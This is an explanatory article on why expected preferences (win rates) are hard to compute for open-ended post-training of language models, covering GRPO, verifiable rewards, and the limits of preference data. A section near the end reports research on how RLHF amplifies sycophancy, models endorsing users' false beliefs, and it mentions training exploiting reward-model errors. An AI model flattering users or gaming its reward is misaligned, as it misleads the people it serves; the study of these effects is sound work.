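# Why expected preferences are hard to compute for open-ended alignment tasks

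## What is an expected preference, and why does training need one?

An expected preference, also called an expected win rate, is the probability that a person or a judge would prefer one response to another, averaged over everything the language models producing them might write. Developers use it in post-training, when they take a model that has learned to predict text and adjust it to give more useful answers. To do this, they need a number that goes up when the answers get better. Such a number is easy to find for arithmetic but harder to find for requests for advice, where the expected preference is the usual candidate.

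A developer can draw a thousand responses from a model to the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" and have a short program compare each final number with 408. If 830 match, the model's pass rate (the share of responses that are correct) is 83% on this question. This calculation doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

Suppose a user writes, "My brother wants to borrow money for the third time this year. What should I tell him?" A thousand responses to this might all be different. They might include advice to refuse kindly, advice to lend with written terms, and questions about what happened to the first two loans. Several would be fine, a few would be bad, and two sensible readers could rank them differently. Saying that a model does well here can only mean something like "readers tend to prefer its responses to the alternatives." A definition has to specify which readers and which alternatives.

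The multiplication is a verifiable task, since a program or an answer key can mark the response. The question about the brother is open-ended, because it has many acceptable responses of different quality and no answer key. In *Lecture 8* of an online course on post-training, Lambert gives other open-ended examples, such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. Practitioners prefer verifiable tasks where they can get them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, says that a checking program takes almost no compute to run and returns the same score every time, whereas a learned scorer is an approximation with errors that training can exploit. The book advises making a task verifiable if at all possible, but concedes that this mostly can't be done for open-ended helpfulness.

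### From one comparison to an average

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and each run draws one of them. Researchers call this distribution a policy and write π(y | x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a policy in that field maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a chatbot, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response.

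Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, build the expected preference up in three levels:

- **Response against response.** The preference probability P(y ≻ y′ | x) is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′. It is already an average, over people: count 1 for each person who prefers y, 0 for each who prefers y′ and ½ for a tie, then divide by the number of people.
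- **Response against policy.** P(y ≻ π′ | x) = Σ π′(y′ | x) · P(y ≻ y′ | x), summing over all responses y′. Here one fixed response meets whatever the policy π′ would write, and common opponents count for more than rare ones.
- **Policy against policy.** P(π ≻ π′ | x) = Σ π(y | x) · P(y ≻ π′ | x), summing over all responses y. Now both sides vary.

Finally, averaging over the prompts that users send gives a single number for the two policies, P(π ≻ π′). Since P(π ≻ π′) and P(π′ ≻ π) add up to one, any policy scores exactly ½ against itself.

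*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) calls the same quantity the "pairwise win rate" and uses it to judge a system that draws several responses and keeps the best-scoring one. The paper notes that the definition needs only the preference probability for each pair of responses that can arise. It does not need the Bradley–Terry model, the common assumption that a preference depends only on the difference between two responses' scores.

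*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example of a prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C. People strongly prefer A to B and mildly prefer B to C, but the starting model, π, seldom produces A. Each row below shows one response's chance of beating each of the three, then its average chance of beating a response from π.

| Response | Probability under π | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against π |
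|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Each entry in the last column is an average over opponents, weighted by how often the model writes each one. For A, this is 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.93 = 0.87. A second policy's score against this model is the average of the last column, weighted by the second policy's probabilities. For example, a retrained model that writes A 80% of the time, B 0.1% and C 19.9% scores 0.8 × 0.87 + 0.001 × 0.50 + 0.199 × 0.41, or about 0.78, against the model it started from.

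In this example, the same response B scores 0.50 against the starting model but only 0.20 against the retrained model, because it is now mostly compared with A. An expected preference depends on both the response and the opponent, so the figures go out of date as the model trains.

### Why a single comparison is not enough

Most reinforcement learning for language models repeats one kind of step. The model writes a response, something assigns the response a number, and the training program changes the model's parameters in proportion to that number. As Lambert explains, a positive number makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Zero should therefore mean that the response is as good as what the model typically writes now.

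The expected preference puts it there. Suppose a training step moves a small share ε of the model's probability onto response y, and takes that share from all responses in proportion to their present probabilities. The new policy plays like the old one with probability 1 − ε and writes y with probability ε, so its win rate against the old policy is

(1 − ε) · ½ + ε · P(y ≻ π | x) = ½ + ε · (P(y ≻ π | x) − ½).

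The step helps if y scores above ½ against the current policy and hurts if y scores below it. In the table, A should become more likely and C less likely. B is exactly average, so making it more likely at the expense of all the other responses gains nothing.

If a trainer compares only B and C, it sees B win 60% of the time and moves a tenth of the model's probability from C to B. This raises the win rate against the old model to only 0.51, whereas moving the same tenth from C to A would have raised it to 0.55. The trainer correctly learns that B usually beats C, but not how either response compares with the rest of the model's output.

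A stored pair of responses can also mislead training. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, note that both responses may be better than what the model currently writes, or both may be worse. Training raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. If both are better, this makes the model less likely to write a response that would have improved it. If both are worse, it can make the model more likely to write a bad one.

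Single comparisons can still be useful. Munos and colleagues use one at each step of their training method. They draw a response from the model and an opponent from a second policy, then take the preference probability minus ½ as the signal. Because the opponent comes from the policy they want to measure against, each comparison is a noisy sample of the right average, and the noise cancels over many steps.

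### Is a win rate the right thing to measure?

One could also score a model by its average rating, or by how often it assigns the higher probability to the preferred response in a stored pair. Zhang and Ranganath argue that only a form of win rate is suitable when preference data are all one has. Such data contain prompts, responses from two sources, and a label for which response won. They propose two conditions that any evaluation must meet to respect those data.

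One condition, preference-consistency, applies when there is only one prompt, one response and one rival response. The score must go up whenever the probability that people prefer the response to its rival goes up. Otherwise a model could get a high score for a response that people like less. The other condition, prevalence-consistency, requires scores to be weighted by how often each case occurs. If a model behaves like one policy 30% of the time and like another 70% of the time, its score must be 30% of the first policy's score plus 70% of the second's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of rivals.

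The proof starts with the case of one prompt x, one response y and one rival response y′. Preference-consistency requires the score in this case to be h(P(y ≻ y′ | x)) for some strictly increasing function h. Every policy is a mixture of policies that always give one response, so prevalence-consistency requires the overall score to be the average of h(P(y ≻ y′ | x)) over prompts, responses and rival responses. If h is the identity function, this average is the ordinary win rate.

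The stored-pair measure fails because the model may almost never write the responses in those pairs. The average rating works only if the Bradley–Terry assumption holds.

The result's conditions leave more open than the paper's subtitle, *Everything should be understood through win rate*, might suggest. The function h is a free choice, and it can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model wins each comparison with probability 0.5, while another wins half of its comparisons with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.2. The plain win rate favours the second model, 0.55 to 0.50. If h is the logarithm, which gives more weight to low win probabilities, the first model ranks higher. The evaluator also chooses the prompts, the people whose preferences count, and the rival policy, which Zhang and Ranganath call the anchor.

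Averaging is also an assumption. Someone who cares mostly about the worst response in ten thousand, as a safety tester might, does not want a score that weights responses by how often they occur, and has no reason to accept prevalence-consistency. The condition seems reasonable enough for everyday helpfulness but is much more open to dispute for harmlessness.

### Where the average enters training

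Learning from human preferences, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps in Lambert's account. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect people's preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, which rates the quality of any response with a single number. Third, they have the language model write responses and reinforce the ones that the reward model scores highly.

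Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the last of these steps but replaces the reward model with a function that checks each response. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, a response that passes the check earns a fixed reward, and any other response earns 0. The project applied this method to mathematics and to instructions that a program can check.

As Matrenok and colleagues observe, both approaches optimise a common objective:

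average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where π₀ is the starting model.

The second term penalizes the trained model for drifting from the starting model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence averages, over the responses the trained model writes, the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under the trained model than under the starting model. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two models diverge. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the starting model. The penalty helps preserve fluent and varied writing, and it limits how far training can exploit errors in the reward model. Those errors are less of a concern when a program grades the responses, and Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models now switch the penalty off.

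That leaves the question of where to put zero. A reward of 1, or a rating of 3.8, does not reveal whether a response is better than the model's usual standard. The group-relative advantage is a cheap way to find out. The model writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, each receives a reward r, and the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. A positive advantage means that the response scored above its group's mean, and a negative one that it scored below. *OR Else* (2026) traces the method to DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and adds a small constant to the denominator so that a group of identical rewards does not cause a division by zero. Not everyone keeps the denominator. Dividing by the spread gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly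 all responses earn the same reward, and Lambert describes a variant that subtracts the mean and stops there.

The formula works with any reward. For the multiplication prompt, each r is 1 or 0, and the group's mean estimates the pass rate. For the question about the brother, r might come from a judge like the one in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open language model project whose preference data are based on graded scores. The judge, a large language model, rates each response from 1 to 5 on four aspects, one at a time. For each aspect, *Apertus 1.5* averages the five digits, weighted by the probabilities the judge assigns to them. It then averages the results over the four aspects, so a response can receive a fractional score such as 3.8.

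Suppose four responses to the brother's question score 4.2, 3.8, 3.6 and 3.4 on such a scale. Their mean is 3.75 and their standard deviation about 0.30, which gives advantages of roughly +1.5, +0.2, −0.5 and −1.2. Training would make the top two responses more likely and the other two less likely. But a rating doesn't measure the chance of beating another response, so treating these advantages as preferences requires a further assumption about how the judge's points translate into people's choices.

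## Why is the calculation easy when answers are right or wrong?

With an answer key, only one property of a response matters, and the average over pairs of responses shrinks to a subtraction between two pass rates. Write c(y) = 1 if response y is correct and c(y) = 0 if it is not. A judge who cares only about correctness always prefers a correct response to an incorrect one, and has no reason to choose between two correct responses or two incorrect ones. If ties count as one half, then

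P(y ≻ y′) = ½ + (c(y) − c(y′))/2.

This equals 1 when only y is correct, 0 when only y′ is correct, and ½ otherwise. Now let y come from a policy with pass rate p, and y′ from a policy with pass rate p′. The average of c(y) is p and the average of c(y′) is p′, so

P(π ≻ π′) = ½ + (p − p′)/2.

Suppose one model solves a problem 60% of the time and another solves it 40% of the time. The stronger model wins when it is right and the other is wrong, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. They tie when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Adding half the ties to the wins gives 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, which matches the formula's ½ + 0.2/2 = 0.60.

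Counting a tie as half a point is a common convention. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) splits the probability of a tie in the same way to turn a three-outcome model into a two-outcome one. Medical statisticians use a similar method. In *Generalized pairwise comparisons of prioritized outcomes are a powerful and patient-centric analysis*, every treated patient is compared with every control patient, each pair scores +1, −1 or 0, and the average score is the "net benefit" of the treatment. For success-or-failure outcomes this is p − p′, or 0.20 in the example. If ties were ignored, the result would no longer depend only on the gap between the pass rates. *Win Statistics in Observational Cancer Research* also defines a win ratio, which is wins divided by losses. It is 0.36/0.16 = 2.25 for pass rates of 0.6 and 0.4, but 0.27/0.07, or about 3.9, for pass rates of 0.9 and 0.7,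 even though the gap is the same.

A thousand responses from each of two models make a million possible pairs, but the formula gives the exact win rate over all of them once the 2,000 responses have been graded against the answer key. Nobody has to compare responses side by side. The rankings can't form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, because each model is ranked by a single number, its pass rate. The model with the higher pass rate also has the higher win rate against any opponent.

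For a single response against the model's current output, the formula becomes P(y ≻ π) = ½ + (c(y) − p)/2, which is at least ½ for a correct response and at most ½ for an incorrect one. The term c(y) − p is the reward minus the average reward, which is the numerator of the group-relative advantage. When rewards are 0 or 1, subtracting the group's mean therefore estimates how far the expected preference is from ½, up to a factor of two. The only assumption about people's choices is that they care solely about correctness. The arithmetic also holds if the marks come from a fallible checker or a majority vote among the model's own answers, but p is then the rate at which responses are marked correct.

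### How many responses are enough?

If the true pass rate is p, a pass rate estimated from n independent responses has a standard error (its typical distance from p) of √(p(1−p)/n). The table gives this in percentage points.

| Responses | True pass rate 5% | True pass rate 50% | True pass rate 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.7 | 17.7 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
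| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

For the multiplication prompt, the 83% estimated from 1,000 responses is therefore accurate to within about 2.3 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. Halving this margin of error takes four times as many responses.

The formula does not depend on how many responses the model could have written. Neither does the limit on the standard error of a win rate estimated from n independently drawn pairs, which is at most 0.5/√n. So the number of possible responses is not what makes open-ended tasks difficult.

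Benchmarks add a second source of error, because they contain only some of the questions one could ask. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates the variance due to the choice of questions from the variance due to the model's answers. Suppose the model's pass rates on individual questions are evenly spread between 0 and 1. Asking each question twice then cuts the total variance by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. Repetition can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, the score of a model that solves 84% of them has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points.

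### Multiple choice without sampling

Computing the pass rate on a multiple-choice question sometimes requires no sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose a model answers immediately with a letter, and gives B a probability of 0.62, A 0.21, C 0.12 and D 0.05. If B is correct, the pass rate is exactly 0.62. If the correct answer could appear in several forms, such as "B" and "b", the pass rate is the sum of their probabilities. Two models choosing among four letters can produce only sixteen pairs of answers, so even the full double sum from the definition of an expected preference is quick to compute.

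Miller recommends this method wherever it applies, because it removes the variance that comes from the model's answers. It stops working when the model reasons before it answers. The probability of B then depends on the reasoning trace, the text the model writes before its answer, and the true pass rate is an average over all possible traces. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 sequences of 1,000 tokens, far too many to average over directly. The evaluator has to go back to sampling responses and marking them, which still takes little effort.

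Miller advises against simplifying the calculation by turning down the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, because this measures a different policy from the one the evaluator wanted to know about. At temperature zero, the model always picks its most probable token. The pass rate in the example would rise from 0.62 to 1, and on a question where B had a probability of 0.40 and A had 0.45, it would drop from 0.40 to 0.

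### What training does to a pass rate

With right-or-wrong rewards, we can also write down what a training step does. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) does this for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that introduced the group-relative advantage.

Start with the advantage. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its rewards have mean p and standard deviation √(p(1−p)). Ignoring sampling error, the advantage can therefore take only two values:

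- √((1−p)/p) for every correct response
- −√(p/(1−p)) for every incorrect response

These are about 1.73 and −0.58 at p = 0.25, and about 0.33 and −3 at p = 0.9. The rarer outcome gives the model the stronger push, towards successes when it usually fails and away from failures when it usually succeeds.

GRPO updates the policy to maximise the average advantage minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. If the model could take on any probability distribution, the best policy would have a simple form. Each response's new probability would be its probability under the starting model, multiplied by exp(advantage/β) and divided by a normalising factor Z that makes the new probabilities add up to one.

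In general, Z is a sum over every response the model could write. Here, though, all correct responses share one multiplier and all incorrect responses share another. If p₀ is the starting model's pass rate, and A₊ and A₋ are the two advantages, then the sum has just two terms:

Z = p₀ · exp(A₊/β) + (1 − p₀) · exp(A₋/β).

If p₀ = 0.25 and β = 1, a large value chosen to keep the arithmetic readable, the multipliers are 5.65 for correct responses and 0.56 for incorrect ones. The two terms are 0.25 × 5.65 = 1.41 and 0.75 × 0.56 = 0.42, so Z is about 1.83. The new pass rate is the correct responses' share of Z, 1.41/1.83, or 0.77. This calculation doesn't require listing individual responses. With general preferences, multipliers can differ from one response to the next, so the sum does not reduce to two terms.

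Training then repeats the step. The trainer works out new advantages from the current pass rate p and applies them to the starting model again. Substituting the two advantages into the formula gives

new pass rate = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) · exp(−1/(β√(p(1−p))))).

In the example, the pass rate goes from 0.25 to 0.77, then 0.78, then 0.79, and settles near 0.81. That value is a fixed point, which means that putting it into the formula gives the same value back. Mroueh proves that every fixed point is above the starting pass rate, p₀, if p₀ is strictly between 0 and 1. The exponential in the formula is always less than 1, so the denominator is less than 1 + (1 − p₀)/p₀, which equals 1/p₀. The new pass rate is therefore greater than p₀.

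Mroueh's theorem guarantees convergence only for runs that start close enough to a fixed point that satisfies a condition on β, and there can be several fixed points. For some combinations of β and starting pass rate, the pass rate never settles. The analysis also leaves out clipping, which practical versions of GRPO use to limit how much a response's probability can change in one update. If a model never solves a problem, its pass rate on that problem stays at zero because there are no correct responses to reinforce.

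Mroueh also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Its average pass rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Among a few randomly chosen questions, some pass rates climbed quickly to 1, others oscillated, and those that began at zero hardly moved, much as the theory predicts. But the run used β = 0.1, for which the formula predicts a pass rate of nearly 100% on almost any question the model could sometimes solve. Mroueh attributes the gap to computational and statistical errors. Real gradient steps fall well short of the ideal update, and the model was not trained on the test questions.

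### What the division changes

When answers are marked 0 or 1, we can also calculate how much extra weight dividing by the standard deviation gives to very easy and very hard prompts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that if k of G responses are correct, the update points from the average incorrect response towards the average correct one, with strength √(k(G−k))/G. For a group of eight, the strength is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.33 when one is correct, and 0 when none or all are correct.

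With very large groups, this amounts to maximising the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over prompts instead of the average of p. Both quantities rise together on any one prompt, but they give prompts different weights. An extra percentage point on a problem the model solves 5% of the time counts about 2.3 times as much as an extra point on one it solves half the time. Without the division, training maximises the plain pass rate, and with it the expected preference. So even in the easy case, the standard formula maximises something slightly different from the average win rate, which may be good if the developer especially wants progress on hard problems.

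### When every response gets the same mark

If all responses in a group pass, or all of them fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. For a problem with pass rate p and a group of G responses, this happens with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. With eight responses, the probability is 0.8% at a pass rate of 50%, 43% at 90%, and 66% at 5%.

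Real datasets contain many very easy and very hard problems. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems, using 64 recorded attempts at each by the model Llama-3.1-8B. They found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal, as would 17% of groups of 64. On 11.2% of the problems, all 64 attempts had the same result. Bay and Yearick assume these problems would give no signal at any group size, though more attempts would probably have produced a different result on some of them.

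How often a group provides no signal depends on how the model tends to respond as well as on the problem. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions solved only 0.08% of GSM8K problems under one prompt. It usually produced the right answer tags with no real answer inside them. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight contain no correct response. With a different prompt, the model solved 18.3% of problems, and 80% of groups provided a signal.

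Whether a group is silent depends partly on chance in sampling. If a problem has a pass rate of 5% and all eight responses in a group fail, each failure has an expected preference of 0.475 against the model's usual output, but the group's own estimate is 0.5 because it contains no correct response. Another group might contain one. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 156 prompts labeled "unlearnable" through five training runs. Groups of eight were silent 68.2% of the time on these prompts, compared with 21.3% on easy ones, yet all 156 produced a usable group at some point.

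If training includes a KL penalty, a group of attempts that all pass or all fail still has some effect on the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 maths problems on which all 512 attempts had passed or all had failed. On these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update.

One remedy is to discard groups whose answers all get the same mark and draw others, as DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, this method learned fastest but needed about 3.5 times as much sampling. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, avoid much of the extra sampling by training a small second model to predict, from the question alone, how much the marks will vary. They then train the main model on questions whose marks are predicted to vary a lot. With the same hardware and number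 of steps, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 52.6% on held-out maths problems, against 48.3% with ordinary GRPO. Both remedies find better questions to train on, but the model still learns nothing from a hard question when all eight attempts fail.

### Differences that a pass or fail leaves out

Eight failures are rarely equally bad. A programmer who found the faulty function but got the fix slightly wrong has done better than one who edited the wrong file, though both fail the tests. Passing solutions differ too. One patch might change three lines, while another rewrites a module and happens to work. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) points out that GRPO gives all passing responses in a group one weight and all failing responses another. In Mroueh's idealised update, the probability of a clumsy correct solution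 rises by the same proportion as that of an elegant one.

In *OmniVerifier-C1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate how much of a ranking is lost when the reward is binary. They study image generators and break each request into K yes-or-no requirements, such as whether the picture contains a baboon and whether the view is from above. They define an image's true quality as the number of requirements it meets. The binary reward is 1 if the image meets all K requirements and 0 otherwise.

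Draw two images of different quality. If one is perfect, the binary reward ranks the pair correctly. If neither is perfect, both get 0 and the reward can't rank them. Two perfect images have the same quality by definition, so that case doesn't arise. If q_k is the probability that an image meets exactly k requirements, the share of unequal pairs that the binary reward ranks correctly is

2·q_K·(1 − q_K) / (1 − Σ q_k²), summing over k from 0 to K.

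For example, suppose there are three requirements, and the chances of meeting none, one, two or all of them are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Among pairs of images that meet different numbers of requirements, the share that includes a perfect image is 0.32/0.74, or 43%. The other 57% are pairs of imperfect images. As perfect images become rarer, the share falls towards zero. A model is in the same situation when it faces problems it almost never solves.

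The proof doesn't depend on the responses being images, so it also applies to code that meets some of its requirements. But the requirements must cover everything that matters, and they must all matter equally. Liu and colleagues tested partial credit by training the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and scoring it on GenEval, which measures whether pictures match their descriptions. The score rose from 0.66 to 0.68 with a binary reward and from 0.66 to 0.77 with a graded one.

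Software tasks often have no list of requirements to count. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) returns to pairwise comparison instead. Wu, Zhao and colleagues train agents to fix bugs in real code repositories, where a test suite determines whether each attempt passes. Their method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding, sorts the attempts at a task into passes and failures and compares attempts only within each group.

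The judge is the model in training. It sees summaries of two attempts, along with a correct patch that the agent never had, and picks the attempt with better debugging behaviour. For failed attempts, better behaviour mostly means progress towards the real bug. For passing attempts, it means an efficient, targeted fix that is unlikely to break anything else. The judge also rates its preference as slight, clear or strong. A Bradley–Terry model turns these judgements into scores, which become small bonuses and penalties on top of the test result. Wu and colleagues limit these adjustments so that every passing attempt still gets a higher total reward than every failing one.

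In the main experiments they adjusted only the failures, by at most 0.15. After 400 training steps, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 34.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs, compared with 32.1% when it learned from test results alone. A 32-billion-parameter model improved from 34.4% to 35.5% after 270 steps. The comparisons added about 20% to the smaller model's training time. The gains are modest, and the reported error margins come from repeated evaluations, so they don't include variation between training runs. But random bonuses of the same size gave no improvement, which suggests that the judge's verdicts were informative.

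Wu and colleagues also tried ranking different groups, using the 14-billion-parameter model and 270 training steps.

| Attempts ranked | Average tasks solved | Solved in at least one of three tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 45.0% |
| Passes only | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| Passes and failures | 33.1% | 44.6% |
| Failures only | 33.2% | 46.6% |

Ranking the failed solutions helped most, and ranking the passing ones added little. Differences between passing solutions may still matter. SWE-bench Verified scores a patch by running tests, so a model that learned to write cleaner and safer fixes would not score higher unless it also fixed more bugs.

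## What exactly goes wrong when answers are better or worse by degrees?

Whether code passes its tests is binary, but the quality of code looks like a continuum, as Askell, Bai and colleagues observed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). When answers vary by degrees, there are five possible reasons why an expected preference might be harder to compute:

1. Graded scores might be noisier, so that averaging them takes more samples.
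2. The average score and the expected preference can favour different models.
3. Comparisons show which response is better, but not by how much.
4. Differently worded responses do not fall into a few classes, so nobody can shorten the sum over responses.
5. No answer key says which of two responses is better, so someone has to estimate every term in the average.

The first of these is false. The other four are real, but they cause different problems, and some tasks have only one or two of them.

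### Graded scores are not noisier

Take any score s between 0 and 1, with mean m. Since s is never above 1, s² is never above s, so the average of s² is at most m. The variance is the average of s² minus m², which gives

variance ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m).

The two sides are equal only if s² = s for every response, so every score must be 0 or 1. For a given mean score, right-or-wrong marking therefore has the highest variance.

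With 100 responses and a mean of 0.5, a 0/1 score has a standard error of √(0.25/100) = 0.05. A score spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12 and a standard error of about 0.029, so it reaches the same precision with a third as many responses. The bound applies to any scale with a top and a bottom, because one can rescale it to run from 0 to 1, but it doesn't apply to a reward model whose scores have no limits.

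A graded task is therefore no harder to average than a right-or-wrong one if people trust the scale. The share of tests that a program passes is one such scale. Matrenok and colleagues used this share as the reward to train a model on LeetCode programming problems, and the model's average pass percentage rose from 20.9 to 32.7. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses and so uses only the order of the scores, reached 30.2. The gap is not much larger than the error margins, but it fits the team's view that turning such a score into preferences loses information.

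### The better average can lose most comparisons

Suppose a judge scores responses out of 10 and always prefers the one with the higher score. Model A always scores 5. Model B scores 10 with probability 0.4 and 4 with probability 0.6. B's mean score is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, compared with 5 for A. But A wins whenever B scores 4, so the judge prefers A 60% of the time.

This can't happen with right-or-wrong marks, because the difference between two scores equals the outcome, which is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. In the example above, the differences are +1 and −5, but the outcomes are +1 and −1, so they don't show the size of the loss.

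More sampling won't resolve the disagreement, because both numbers are correct but measure different things. Which one to use depends on the objective. Model A will probably give the better answer to a single question, but B is the better choice if the user will ask hundreds of questions and the benefits add up.

Counting wins can favor the worse model because it ignores how much better each answer is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example in which two models answer three prompts. The first model fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. The second has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three prompts, but hardly anyone would prefer to deploy it.

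Zhang and Ranganath, who defend win rates, could reply that preference data do not record those 100 units. This is a good argument about what one can conclude from comparisons, but it doesn't show that a developer should want the stylish model.

A developer who trains a reward model has already made a choice of this kind, perhaps without noticing. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the gap between two responses' rewards is the log-odds of the preference, ln(P/(1 − P)), whose size grows without limit as P approaches 0 or 1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to endorse a user's false beliefs. It points out that people can prefer the agreeing response in most pairs while the correcting responses still earn the higher mean reward, because a few large losses for the agreeing responses can outweigh their many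 narrow wins.

For example, suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses beat a polite correction with probability 0.6, and the tenth is so bad that it wins with probability 0.01. Agreement wins 54% of the time overall. But the log-odds of winning are +0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average reward gap is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.1, which favors the correction.

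The relevant summary of the rewards also depends on how strongly the developer trains the model. Shapira and colleagues show that if training keeps the model close to its starting point, sycophancy rises when agreeing responses have the higher mean reward. With stronger training, the change depends on the average of exp(reward/β), where β is the weight on the KL penalty. A few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can dominate this average, so sycophancy can rise even when agreeing responses have the lower mean reward.

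Their experiment suggests that the mean reward is still a useful guide. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more responses, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreement had the higher mean and decreased on the others.

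### Comparisons give order but not distance

If model B's best score were 5.5 instead of 10, every comparison with model A would come out the same, since 5.5 still beats 5 and 5 still beats 4. But B's mean would drop from 6.4 to 4.6, which is below A's. Someone who sees only the outcomes of the comparisons can't distinguish these two cases, so they can't tell which model has the higher mean.

Collecting more comparisons does not help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that no amount of preference data can distinguish two reward functions that produce exactly the same preferences. They add that this ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. Picking the best response from a fixed list meets this condition, because it requires only the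 order of the responses. Maximising an average can fail to meet it, because that may require weighing a gain in one place against a loss in another.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives an example where this fails. A model has three strategies for answering but cannot tell three prompts apart, so it must use the same strategy for all of them. The numbers below fit that example.

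| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

C has the highest total score but never comes first on any prompt. Zhao and colleagues treat standard RLHF as equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that here gives a strategy one point for each rival it beats on each prompt. A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so training picks A. If C scored 0.1 on every prompt instead of 0.9, A would be the right choice, but all the comparisons would stay the same, so no method that uses only comparisons can be right in both cases.

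They also prove that for any pretrained model and any training method that uses only comparisons, there is some objective on which the method falls short of the best achievable average. It falls short by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons during training.

The theorem describes the worst case, so a developer can't use it to estimate how far a typical objective would fall short. It also assumes the model can't fit its strategy to each prompt. A model that could tell the three prompts apart would use A on the first two and B on the third, and it could learn this from the ranking of answers alone. Zhao and colleagues think the limitation matters most for reasoning. Habits such as backtracking, where a model revises earlier steps, resemble strategy C. They make answers more reliable across many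 questions, but a reader may prefer a cleaner answer to any one of them.

Whitfill and Slocum found signs of such trade-offs in practice. In a DPO run, they tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples. The overall loss fell, but on 27% of the examples it ended higher than it began. The training data didn't show whether doing worse on those examples was worthwhile.

How often people choose one response over another doesn't reliably show the distance between them. The Bradley–Terry model infers distances from these frequencies, but Whitfill and Slocum give a counterexample. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with it, and nearly everyone would prefer accurate health advice to dangerous advice. The frequencies are about the same, even though the choice about health advice has much higher stakes. Most datasets also contain only one verdict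 for each pair, which gives no frequency to work from.

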